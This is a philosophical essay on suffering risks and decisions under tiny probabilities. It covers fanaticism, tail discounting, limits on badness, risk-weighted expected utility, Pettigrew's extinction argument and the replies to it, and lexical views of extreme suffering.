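One good reason to refuse the mugger has nothing to do with small probabilities. Another reader pointed out that if you take such threats seriously, anyone can control you by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers. A reputation for never giving in discourages people from trying, as it does with threats between AI systems. But this reason applies only to threats. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint and appeals only to the tiny but realistic chance that everyday actions affect the future of humanity. The stranger makes no threat, so refusing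 on principle gains nothing.

### Fanaticism and tail dominance

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives a precise definition of fanaticism. Applied to suffering, it is the claim that for any guaranteed amount of suffering and any probability above zero, there is some larger, finite amount of suffering such that a risk of it at that probability is worse than the guaranteed amount. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, likewise states the view for bad outcomes as well as good ones. Anyone who ranks options by expected suffering has to accept fanaticism, because a large enough amount of suffering makes up for any low probability above zero.

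Tail dominance is a different claim from fanaticism. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the future contains 10,000 units of suffering, and otherwise it contains 1 unit. The worst 1 percent of futures then hold 99 percent of expected suffering, but preparing for a 1 percent risk is not fanatical. People insure their houses against fires, which are less likely. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) criticizes the spread of the term "Pascal's mugging" to any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes.

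Whether tail dominance is Pascalian depends on how far out in the tail the suffering lies. Under the lognormal model with σ = 2.33, the worst 1 percent of futures account for half of expected suffering, but the worst 1 in 10,000 account for only 8 percent, so someone who ignored the latter would reach nearly the same conclusions. With σ = 5, the worst 1 in 10,000 account for 90 percent, and ignoring them would greatly change the conclusions.

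Most people find fanaticism absurd at first. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about low probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1 percent s-risk is too unlikely to matter. They are a weaker reason to distrust the same feeling about a risk of one in 10¹⁶, because people who wrongly treat 1 percent as zero may still be right to treat one in 10¹⁶ as zero.

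### A chain of small steps

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a devil who offers a dying person a long series of trades, each for ten times as many years of happy life at a slightly lower probability. They note that the argument also works for years of suffering, with each step multiplying the suffering by ten and lowering its probability by 0.1 percent.

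| Step | Years of suffering | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 6,904 | 1 followed by 6,904 zeros | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each step seems to make things worse. Almost anyone would rather face a certain year of suffering than a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. If every step does make things worse, and "worse than" carries over from one comparison to the next, the last row is worse than the first. A certain year of suffering is then preferable to a risk of less than one in 10²¹ of the suffering in the last row, which is the fanatical conclusion.

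Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has at least one of three unwelcome features. It can be fanatical, which they call "reckless". It can be "timid", meaning that at some point no increase in suffering, however large, outweighs a tiny drop in its probability. Or it can make "worse than" intransitive, so that A is worse than B and B is worse than C, but A is not worse than C.

Timidity might seem acceptable, and Wilkinson grants that a person could stop at some step. He has a further argument addressed to people who do. Suppose somebody holds that a one-in-a-trillion risk of suffering, whatever the amount, is never worse than a year of certain suffering. Wilkinson asks how that person would compare the same risk with a minute of certain suffering.

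Suppose a one-in-a-trillion risk of some vast amount of suffering is worse than a minute of suffering that is certain. If we multiply all the suffering by 525,600, the number of minutes in a year, the probabilities and proportions stay the same, but the ranking changes because the certain harm is now a year. Wilkinson thinks the choice of scale should not matter if each unit of suffering is as bad as any other.

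If the risk isn't worse than even a minute or a second of mild pain that is certain to happen, there must be a sharp break somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty. Two almost identical probabilities will lie on either side of the break, and lifelong agony for 10⁸⁰ people at the lower one will count as no worse than a second of mild pain at the higher one. Wilkinson considers both results more absurd than fanaticism. I don't think they are equally absurd, because anyone who thinks badness has an upper limit already expects scale to matter.

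### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it.

The simplest way to discount small probabilities is to set a threshold, such as one in a million, and ignore every outcome less likely than that. This fails because any outcome can be divided into finer ones. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will suffer for ten years, and a million equally likely ways for those years to go. Each way has a probability of one in two million, so a person who applies the rule to each separately would ignore the entire 50 percent risk.

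Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from best to worst and ignoring a small fraction at each end, such as 1 in 100,000, except to break ties. This "tail discounting" gives the same answer however finely we divide the outcomes. But if two risks have almost the same probability and fall on either side of the threshold, avoiding the likelier one takes priority even if the other involves vastly more suffering. Tail discounting also rules out few long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of enough suffering still outweighs any amount of certain suffering, which is hardly less fanatical than acting on a chance of 0.00001.

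Smith argues that we may ignore small probabilities because nobody can calculate them exactly. Any sensible rule has to allow a margin of error, so if we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore outcomes with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson answers that the new cutoff would need its own margin of error, and so on until we could ignore everything. He adds that Smith seems to prefer a threshold that shrinks when the possible outcomes are few and improbable, and a threshold like that does not rule out fanaticism.

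Monton appeals to the shortness of life. A gambler who plays often enough ends up near the average payoff, but a person who spends a lifetime on one-in-a-billion chances will almost certainly die without a win. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, and if they all take such chances, some will succeed.

That reply fits separate gambles, such as research projects that might each cure a different disease. It fits the far future less well, because the far future happens only once. If 10,000 people each lower the probability of the same catastrophe by one in a billion, together they lower it by one in 100,000, so most likely none of them will have made any difference.

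### Capping how bad suffering can be

Another response is that badness has a limit, so that beyond some point more suffering makes the world hardly any worse and the mugger gains little by naming larger numbers. Weighting probabilities by one's attitude to risk does not avoid fanaticism unless there is also such a limit. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of a limit on badness, since an extra year of a miserable life does not seem any less bad because many other people are miserable.

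A cap also makes the importance of helping someone depend on distant events. Suppose that s years of suffering have a badness of s/(s + 10¹²), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If nothing else in the universe suffers, sparing people a million years of suffering lowers the total badness by about one millionth. If distant galaxies already contain 10¹⁶ years of suffering, the same act lowers it by about 10⁻¹⁴, a hundred million times less, even though the people we could help are in the same situation.

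It can even encourage long shots. Suppose we are nearly sure that the galaxies contain that much suffering, with a one-in-a-million chance that they contain none. A project that prevents a billion years of suffering in the likely case then counts for less than one that prevents a hundred million years only in the unlikely case.

The cap can make people reckless with ordinary probabilities too. Beckstead and Thomas give an example about happy lives that we can reverse. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of suffering is already extremely close to the limit. A coin toss between 10¹⁰ years and one hour of suffering would then be worse than a coin toss between 10⁸⁰ years and one second less than an hour, because shortening the hour by a second counts for more than making the longer suffering 10⁷⁰ times as long.

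### What fanatics have to accept

Fanaticism has its own paradoxes. In a suffering version of the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the result is 2ⁿ years of suffering. Each possible result adds one year to the expected suffering (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the expected suffering is infinite, although the actual result is always finite. A fanatic would accept any finite amount of suffering to avoid the game, yet would judge every possible result to be less bad than the game seemed beforehand.

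Even if the game stops after a million tosses, expected suffering is a million years, and nearly all of it comes from outcomes that nobody will ever see. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops new ways of valuing infinite options but expresses doubt that they solve the problem of fanaticism, because it also arises with very large, finite stakes.

If infinite suffering is possible, it dominates expected suffering completely. Beckstead and Thomas show that under very weak assumptions a fanatic must regard any chance of infinite suffering, however small, as worse than any finite amount that is certain. They leave open which of the costs is the least bad, while Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. Bottomley and Williamson continue the dispute in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (*Ethics*, 2024).

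### Small differences in probability

Real choices rarely look like the mugging. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that a voter's candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning, and one vote increases that chance slightly rather than raising it from zero. Similarly, one person's work to prevent a catastrophe might make a tiny difference to a probability that isn't itself small, for example by lowering it from 20 percent to 19.999999 percent.

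Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism in practice needs a rule about small differences. For instance, the rule might be to always choose a guaranteed benefit for everyone over a sufficiently small change in the probability of something terrible. Tarsney proves that such a rule leads to circular choices.

Suppose a lottery with 1,000 equally likely tickets will decide how much suffering there is, and at first every ticket stands for 2,000 units. Someone offers to take 1 unit off every ticket in exchange for adding 1,001 units to ticket one. A person who ignores chances of 1 in 1,000 accepts, since the relief is certain and the harm very unlikely. The next offer takes another unit off every ticket and adds 1,001 to ticket two, and so on through all the tickets. After 1,000 trades, each ticket has lost 1,000 units and gained 1,001. The result is 2,001 units for certain, which is worse than the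 2,000 at the start.

Someone who ignored only differences below one in 10¹⁵ would need about 10¹⁵ trades to complete the circle. But the circle still shows how a society that dismisses each tiny risk separately can end up with a large total risk.

Tarsney also finds that the usual remedies do not remove fanaticism about small differences in probability. With tail discounting, lowering the risk of a catastrophe from 50 percent to just under 50 percent counts exactly as much as it would in an ordinary expected value calculation. A cap on badness can make tiny changes in probability count for more. If an astronomically bad future is already very likely, a small relief for everyone counts for very little, because it would mostly occur in a world near the cap.

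He recommends a middle position that permits work on improbable catastrophes without requiring it. On this view, a person may have no settled preference between a certain benefit and a tiny change in the probability of disaster, and may choose either, as long as later choices do not contradict earlier ones. In the lottery, this person could accept 999 trades but would refuse the last.

### Uncertainty about everything else

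Another proposal, from Tarsney, is to compare options by stochastic dominance, that is, by their chances of reaching each level of value instead of by their averages. Taken alone, neither a certain small harm nor a tiny risk of a vast one dominates the other, but that changes once we add uncertainty about how good or bad the rest of the universe is.

Suppose we must choose between one certain death and a one-in-a-billion risk of an enormous number of deaths, and our uncertainty about the rest of the universe follows a Cauchy distribution whose middle half spans two billion lives. The certain death raises the chance that the universe turns out worse than its median by about 3 in 10 billion. The gamble raises that chance by 5 in 10 billion, because the universe would otherwise be better than the median half the time, and the gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of pushing it below the median.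 If the gamble's possible harm is large enough, the gamble also raises the chance of falling below any other level by more than the certain death does. The certain death is then the better choice, and we can conclude this without calculating an average.

In general, the smaller the probability, the wider the distribution has to be. For the mugger's probability of one in 10¹⁶, half the spread would have to be at least 10¹⁶ lives for each life at stake. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets makes the background wide enough for risks of one in a billion, and probably for much smaller ones. If a risk is too small for the background, people may either refuse or accept the gamble.

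The result does not carry over neatly to people who count only suffering, because it needs a total that can be better or worse without limit, such as happiness minus suffering. Suffering can't fall below zero, so the background has a minimum. Adding a sure harm rules out ending up at that minimum, while the gamble will almost certainly add no harm and so leaves the minimum possible. Neither option then dominates the other.

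Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to argue against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose such a person is uncertain about life in the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilization that archaeologists know little about. If that uncertainty is wide enough, stochastic dominance requires them to avoid the tiny risk of vast harm, as a fanatic would. Yet they know that years of research would remove the uncertainty and make the risk acceptable again, whatever the research revealed. Wilkinson thinks it irrational to hold a judgment that any further evidence would overturn.

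The example relies on an uncertainty that no historian has. The Indus Valley had a limited population, so uncertainty about how much good or bad happened there cannot have the very long tails that the argument needs. Uncertainty about the whole universe may have such tails, but research could not remove it.

### Whether suffering risks are negligible

Much of this debate is irrelevant unless s-risks are very improbable. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Non-Negligible*, grants that it may be sane to ignore extremely small probabilities, but argues that the probability of an s-risk is not that small. One reason is that there are many separate routes to astronomical suffering. Another is that the mechanisms are familiar, since cruelty, indifference and nature have already caused suffering on a huge scale. New technology could open further routes, and a larger population would mean more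 potential victims.

The point about separate routes depends on how improbable each route is. Ten independent routes at 1 in 10,000 each give a total probability of about 1 in 1,000, which is well worth worrying about, but ten at 1 in a billion each give only about 1 in 100 million. The total probability grows at most in proportion to the number of routes, so it would take at least a million routes at 1 in a billion to reach 1 in 1,000.

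The routes are also not independent, but this sharply lowers the total only if an assumption they share is very improbable. Suppose all ten require software that can suffer, and the chance that this is possible is 1 in 10. If each route would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance, its overall probability is still 1 in 10,000, and the total is still about 1 in 1,000. But if the chance that software could suffer were only 1 in 10,000, the total could be at most 1 in 10,000, even if all ten routes were certain in that case.

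A shared assumption means that a single discovery could change the whole estimate. The Center notes that proof that digital minds are impossible would not remove the dangers of animal farming or permanent tyranny. But both would probably have to spread far beyond Earth to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. If large-scale space settlement turned out to be impossible, most of the routes to suffering on that scale would be ruled out at once.

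The argument from familiar mechanisms is stronger. By-product suffering becomes astronomical only if a civilization grows vast, its members mistreat or neglect some of the beings in it, and nobody stops them. Putting the probability of all three at one in a billion means giving each condition a chance of about 1 in 1,000, on average. That seems far too low for the second and third, given how long people have tolerated slavery and factory farming. No comparable record supports the mugger's story, because nobody has ever seen magic powers at work.

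The Center observes that in a huge civilization, a disaster that affected only a tiny fraction of the population could still cause astronomical suffering. This argument from population makes s-risks more probable by counting relatively mild ones, but it doesn't show that the worst futures, which may hold most of the expected suffering, are probable enough to consider.

Suppose ordinary s-risks have a total probability of 1 in 100 and would involve 1,000 units of suffering, for an expected 10 units. Suppose an extreme s-risk has a probability of 1 in a billion and would involve 10¹² units, for an expected 1,000. The probability of s-risks as a whole is far from negligible, but 99 percent of their expected suffering comes from a scenario that most people who ignore small probabilities would ignore. Someone who accepts the Center's argument should therefore take s-risks seriously without assuming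 that optimized suffering dominates them.

### One scenario, the whole category or one person's share

People who ignore small probabilities still have to decide which probability to look at. Suppose there are 100 independent scenarios, each with a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 people working on prevention can together lower the total risk by a fifth. Someone with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would ignore each scenario alone but count the total risk, which is about 1 in 10,000. They would also count the group's reduction in risk, about 1 in 50,000, but ignore one person's average share of it, about 1 in 50 million.

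| Event | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One particular scenario happens | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ignore |
| At least one scenario happens | about 1 in 10,000 | Count |
| The 1,000 people together prevent a catastrophe | about 1 in 50,000 | Count |
| One of them prevents a catastrophe | about 1 in 50 million | Ignore |

The world and the threshold are the same in every row. Someone could describe s-risks one at a time to dismiss them, or together to support funding work on them.

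Tail discounting settles part of this, because it doesn't depend on how we group the scenarios. If all 100 are worse than anything else that could happen and have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, ignoring the worst 1 in 100,000 futures removes only a tenth of that probability. One person's contribution then counts in full, because slightly lowering the total affects futures outside the ignored part. But if the combined probability were only one in a million, even eliminating every scenario would count for nothing.

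The rule also ignores how much the worst scenarios differ in severity. Suppose one of the 100 scenarios is a thousand times as bad as the others. If it is prevented, one of the milder scenarios takes its place among the ignored futures, so preventing it counts only as much as preventing a milder one. People who follow the rule can care about s-risks, but they have no special reason to care about the worst of them.

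Kosonen, in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, argues that people can ignore small probabilities and still have reason to prioritize the far future. Much of the disagreement concerns the last row of the table. If each of the 1,000 people considers only their own effect, they will all do something else, and the fifth of the risk they could have removed together will remain. Tarsney thinks that outcomes matter, rather than how much of them one person can claim, which favors looking at the combined effect. The fair comparison is then between removing a fifth of the risk and everything else the 1,000 people could have done with their time.

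## Moral views that give worst outcomes extra weight

People who treat small probabilities as zero give the rarest catastrophes less weight than their share of expected suffering would justify. Other people give them more, because they dislike risk or think extreme suffering is bad out of proportion to its amount. Some of these views raise the share held by the worst 1 percent of futures. Others change which quantity to add up, so the share must be recalculated.

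### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

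The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice. It uses a risk function r, which turns each probability into a number between 0 and 1. The weight of an outcome is r(the chance of a result at least that good) minus r(the chance of a better one). An option's risk-weighted expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' values multiplied by these weights. If r(p) = p, each weight is the outcome's probability. If r(p) = p^k with k above 1, the person is risk averse.

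When k = 2, an option's value is the average value of the worse of two futures drawn at random. The worst possible outcome, with a small probability s, counts if either draw produces it, so its weight is 1 − (1 − s)², or almost 2s. The best possible outcome, with probability p, counts only if both draws produce it, so its weight is p². For any k, the weights are about k × s and p^k.

So at k = 1.5, a rare worst outcome gets 1.5 times its usual weight, while a best outcome with a probability of one in 100,000 gets only 1/316 of its usual weight. With the same attitude, Pascal would value the mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ happy days at a millionth of a day instead of 100 days, and would treat a threat of 10¹⁸ days of suffering as equivalent to 150 days of suffering instead of 100.

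### The argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew applies the theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life, with pain counting against pleasure. In both the long happy future and the long miserable one, the population stays at 10 billion for a billion years. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

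| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +10¹⁴ | +3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | +10¹¹ | +10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | +100 | +150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² |

A donor can support a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, support a charity that raises it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity, or do nothing. The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. If the donor maximizes expected value, supporting the first charity is worth about a billion happy years. Pettigrew finds that for a donor with k of 1.5 or more, supporting the second charity is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than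 supporting the first.

If survival becomes slightly more likely, the weights of the best and worst futures both change by an amount proportional to k, so that factor cancels. Preventing extinction is then worthwhile if p^k × 10¹⁹ + 10¹¹ is greater than s × 10¹⁹, where p and s are the probabilities of the long happy and long miserable futures. With Pettigrew's numbers, the two sides are equal when k is about 1.41. A person with that attitude, which is not extremely cautious, would give up an even chance of seeing 100 birds to be sure of seeing about 38.

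Pettigrew shows that the result for k of at least 1.5 holds whatever the probability of extinction this century. Including animals or digital minds doesn't change the result if they multiply every value by the same factor. But the result does depend on the probability of the miserable future. If that probability were below about one in 100 million, the middling future alone would outweigh the miserable one, and hardly any degree of risk aversion would favor extinction. No one can estimate the probability of such an event precisely enough to distinguish one in 10 million from one in 100 million.

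The result is also weaker if some kinds of value, such as art and knowledge, have no negative counterpart. At k = 1.5, preventing extinction would be the better option if art and knowledge made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. At k = 1.6, they would have to make it more than 8 times as good.

### The effect on the ranking of bad outcomes

Pettigrew's result comes mostly from risk aversion reducing the weight of the happy future. Risk aversion changes the relative weights of bad outcomes much less. It multiplies the weight of any rare catastrophe by about k, so the relative importance of two such catastrophes stays about the same. A rare harm gains somewhat less than a factor of k relative to a likely one, because the likely harm gains weight too.

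For someone with k = 2, the break-even probability of the vast future in the opening example falls from one in 20,000 to about one in 27,000. If suffering follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the same risk aversion raises the share of the worst 1 percent of futures from 37 to 40 percent. At σ = 3, it raises the share from 75 to 76 percent. Uncertainty about σ therefore affects the share far more than attitudes to risk do.

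Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes Buchak's judgment that a reasonable person may care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. If the weighting follows a power function, this limit implies an exponent k of about 2.6, so a rare catastrophe could have its weight multiplied by at most that much.

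Other risk functions could give the worst outcomes much more weight. Suppose r(p) is p/2 up to a probability of 0.999 and then climbs steeply to 1. Someone with this function gives the worse half of outcomes only three times as much weight as the better half, but gives the worst one in a thousand about half of the total weight. Pettigrew and his critics all use power functions in their calculations, and it is hard to think of a reason for a bend at exactly 0.999.

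### Replies to Pettigrew

Pettigrew's argument so far applies only to risk-averse donors. He extends it to everyone by arguing that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. His example is a climber leading seven others, all roped together, who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. Most people are risk averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

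Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue instead that the leader in the climbing case should turn back because people have a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is in general.

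They add that deferring to future people's attitudes to risk breaks down when a choice determines who will exist. Suppose a woman can either have a child in her turbulent twenties or wait and have a different child in her thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other.

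Mogensen argues that Pettigrew's appeal to deference doesn't fit a morality concerned only with outcomes. Suppose two people each have 5 units of welfare, and someone proposes a coin toss that would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so a utilitarian should toss the coin. But if both people have k = 2, the toss is worth only 2.75 to each, and both would refuse it. Respecting their attitudes means accepting that refusal, but Pettigrew's method overrides it because it applies the risk function to total welfare. Mogensen concludes that respect for others' attitudes might favor extinction only for people who reject the utilitarian approach that Pettigrew set out to test.

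The most practical objection comes from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, who point out that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to make a miserable future mediocre or happy than to prevent it through extinction. Working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming is a direct way to do this. Voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation, so the realistic means are war, engineered disease or dangerous AI, all of which could make a long miserable future more likely.

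They also show that fear of great risks can conflict with concern about great suffering. Suppose each civilization has a 30 percent chance of becoming a dystopia and otherwise becomes a utopia. Humanity can go extinct now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilization on another planet before going extinct itself. If a planetary dystopia is worth −100 and a utopia +100, a person with k = 2 values extinction now at −2 and waiting at −15.5. Waiting is valued lower because it adds a middling outcome, no civilization on the other planet, which takes more weight from the best result than from the worst. But waiting also halves the other planet's expected suffering, from 30 units to 15, so someone minimizing expected suffering would wait.

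Risk-weighting therefore mostly shifts the question from whether the tail dominates to how to balance good futures against bad ones. Pettigrew says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw, and he doesn't urge anyone to hasten extinction. He hopes only that people will think more carefully about risk. He had earlier criticized the theory he uses here, claiming that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2020) defends the theory against that claim.

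### Happy lives that add less and less

Some people think that each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the first. Vinding's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* (Center for Reducing Suffering) discusses a 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues in which Americans compared civilizations of different sizes. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but the preference weakened as the numbers grew, and on average they preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers rose.

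The participants may have been thinking of overcrowding, although the researchers told them that the planets had ample resources. None of the comparisons involved more than 10 billion people, so Vinding has to extrapolate to a civilization spread across galaxies. He concludes that governments that represented these preferences would prioritize preventing large miserable populations over creating large happy ones.

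Under such a view, a civilization's size can determine whether it is good on balance. Suppose 99 percent of people are happy and 1 percent miserable, and the total value of happy lives levels off at the equivalent of 10¹² of them, while misery counts in full. At a population of 10 billion, the happiness outweighs the misery 98 to 1. At 10¹⁶, the happiness is worth no more than 10¹² lives and the misery amounts to 10¹⁴, so the misery outweighs the happiness 100 to 1.

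The tail share of expected suffering stays the same, because suffering still adds up as before. But people who care about happiness now have nearly as much reason to focus on suffering as people who don't, at least in very large futures. The probabilities still determine whether they should worry more about improbable atrocities or about the small miserable minority in an ordinary galactic civilization.

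Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, show that if value has an upper limit, a tiny share of misery can keep a future from being "mostly great", which they define as at least half as good as the best achievable future. Suppose one star system of happy people already achieves more than half of the highest possible value, and misery counts separately on a scale of the same shape. A civilization that fills 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to misery then contains one star system's worth of misery. That subtracts more than half of the maximum, so the future is not mostly great.

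This example assumes that badness has a limit too, which works against tail dominance. Let the badness of b star systems of misery be b/(b + 1), so that one star system has a badness of 0.5 and a million have just under 1. If one star system of misery has a probability of 50 percent and a million have a probability of one in a thousand, the larger outcome accounts for 0.4 percent of expected badness. If every star system of misery counted equally, it would account for 99.95 percent. On the limited view, it matters most that a future contains almost no misery, and focusing on the very worst futures makes little sense.

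Forethought considers such a limit on badness implausible because, near the limit, a person would have to accept any amount of extra misery in return for a little more happiness. Without the limit, the tail share goes back to what it was, and an even smaller fraction of misery can spoil a good future.

A person could instead subtract the misery from the happiness first and apply a ceiling only to the result. Small amounts of misery then lower a future's value less, but small changes can have strange effects. If a future had a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness to cancel it, adding a single happy star system would make that future mostly great.

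If the value of good futures is capped but the badness of bad ones is not, this method can also favor extinction without any risk aversion. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best achievable future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels out a near-certainty of the best.

### Badness that rises faster than intensity

Another view is that a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad, which can raise the tail share considerably. If intensity follows a lognormal distribution with spread σ, and badness is intensity raised to the power a, then badness follows a lognormal distribution with spread a × σ. Squaring intensity therefore has the same effect on the tail share as doubling its spread.

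In the earlier model with five independent factors, each uncertain by half an order of magnitude, the worst 1 percent of futures held 60 percent of expected suffering. If badness rises with the square of intensity, the spread of the intensity factor doubles. This raises the overall σ from 2.57 to 3.26 and the share held by the worst 1 percent to about 82 percent.

Optimized suffering also becomes more important. With σ = 1, squaring raises the factor for an optimized mind's more intense pain from 13 to 65. This raises M, the suffering per joule of an optimized mind relative to a by-product one, from 1,300 to 6,500, and lowers the break-even probability from about one in 260 to one in 1,300.

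Squaring intensity also weakens the objection that more intense pain may take proportionally more energy. That objection had cut M to 100, but with squaring, more intense pain is still worse per joule, and M is about 490.

These calculations need an intensity scale that is independent of badness. A scale built by asking how many hours of headache are as bad as an hour of kidney stones already includes the extra badness of intense pain, so squaring the result would count it twice. Much of the disagreement between people who hold this view and people who simply add up suffering may be about what the units mean.

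### Extreme suffering that outranks everything milder

Lexical views go further and hold that some extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* describes one version, in which suffering is extreme when it is so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it.

*Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) sets out the usual objection to the view that no amount of mild discomfort can be worse than torture. For any pain, a slightly milder one seems worse if it lasts long enough. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a vast amount of mild discomfort is worse than torture. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts this sort of conclusion in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026).

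A lexical view can avoid the chain without a sudden break. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) adapts a proof by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to show this. Suppose enough stubbed toes can be worse than one or two seconds of torture, but no number can be worse than three seconds. In the sequence of one stubbed toe, then one, two and three seconds of torture, enough instances of each item are worse than one instance of the next, but no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds of torture.

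For this to work, the total badness of stubbed toes, however many there are, has to level off somewhere between the badness of two and three seconds of torture. That brings back the problem with any limit on badness: further suffering hardly counts near the limit.

Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, adds that people can reach nearly the same priorities without a lexical theory. They may think that badness rises so steeply with intensity that no physically possible amount of mild suffering would be as bad as one instance of the worst suffering. Or they may accept what he calls "lexicality in expectation", the view that the future will contain so much extreme suffering that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse. Someone can hold this second view while giving, for example, a 0.1 percent probability to the extreme suffering turning out less bad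 than the largest possible amount of mild headaches.

Lexicality in expectation is a claim about experiences, so it does not imply tail dominance, which is a claim about futures. Extreme suffering happens now and could happen in almost every future, in which case the worst 1 percent of futures may contain only a small part of it.

In the opening example, the vast future has a probability of one in a thousand and accounts for 95 percent of expected suffering if all suffering counts equally, however intense. Its share of expected extreme suffering can be very different. If a tenth of the ordinary future's suffering is extreme, and the vast future's suffering is mostly the mild discomfort of digital workers, with only one part in 10,000 extreme, the vast future accounts for 2 percent of expected extreme suffering. If it instead consists of minds built to suffer as badly as possible, it accounts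 for 99.5 percent.

A lexical view narrows the question to extreme suffering, so the answer depends more on how bad the experiences are than on how many beings have them. Optimized suffering becomes more important, and mild suffering becomes almost irrelevant even at large scale. The view also leads to a kind of fanaticism when applied to probabilities in the usual way, because any chance of extreme suffering, however small, is then worse than any certain amount of mild suffering.

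Uncertainty about other minds makes these priorities less stark in practice. Vinding compares a billion small animals, each with a 10 percent chance of being capable of extreme suffering, with a million larger animals, each with a 51 percent chance. The expected number capable of it is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so the small animals take priority even though each one probably can't suffer that badly. For the same reason, a likely future with trillions of farmed insects could add more expected extreme suffering than an unlikely one with far fewer victims who would certainly suffer extremely.

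## Other civilizations and the difference humanity makes

The expected suffering of the future includes suffering that would happen whether or not humans survive. If alien civilizations exist, much of the future's suffering may be theirs. Humanity's contribution is the total with humanity minus the total without it, which can be negative.

### Two long tails

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, Vinding observes that discussions of s-risks usually ask only how much suffering human civilization might cause. A civilization powerful enough to cause vast suffering could also prevent it, mostly by averting s-risks that aliens would otherwise bring about. The distribution of humanity's impact then has a long tail on each side, one of suffering caused and one of suffering prevented. (If both tails were heavy enough, the average impact would not exist,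 as in Wilkinson's model of the future, but the examples below assume limits that keep it finite.)

Vinding compares the effects of civilizations on suffering to the effects of individual people on animals. An average person adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but some advocates prevent far more than they cause, and a few people add greatly to it because they enjoy cruelty. He guesses that for humanity as a whole, the tail of outcomes where it causes suffering is larger than the tail where it prevents suffering.

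His simple model has N civilizations that together cause a total of S suffering. Nobody knows what an average civilization is like, so he treats humanity as a random one, which causes S/N in expectation. But the difference humanity makes to the total can be smaller than the suffering it causes. Suppose ten equally bad civilizations divide all the space they can reach, and the other nine would take over humanity's tenth if humans died out. Humanity causes a tenth of the suffering, but the total would be the same without it.

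### Who would settle space instead

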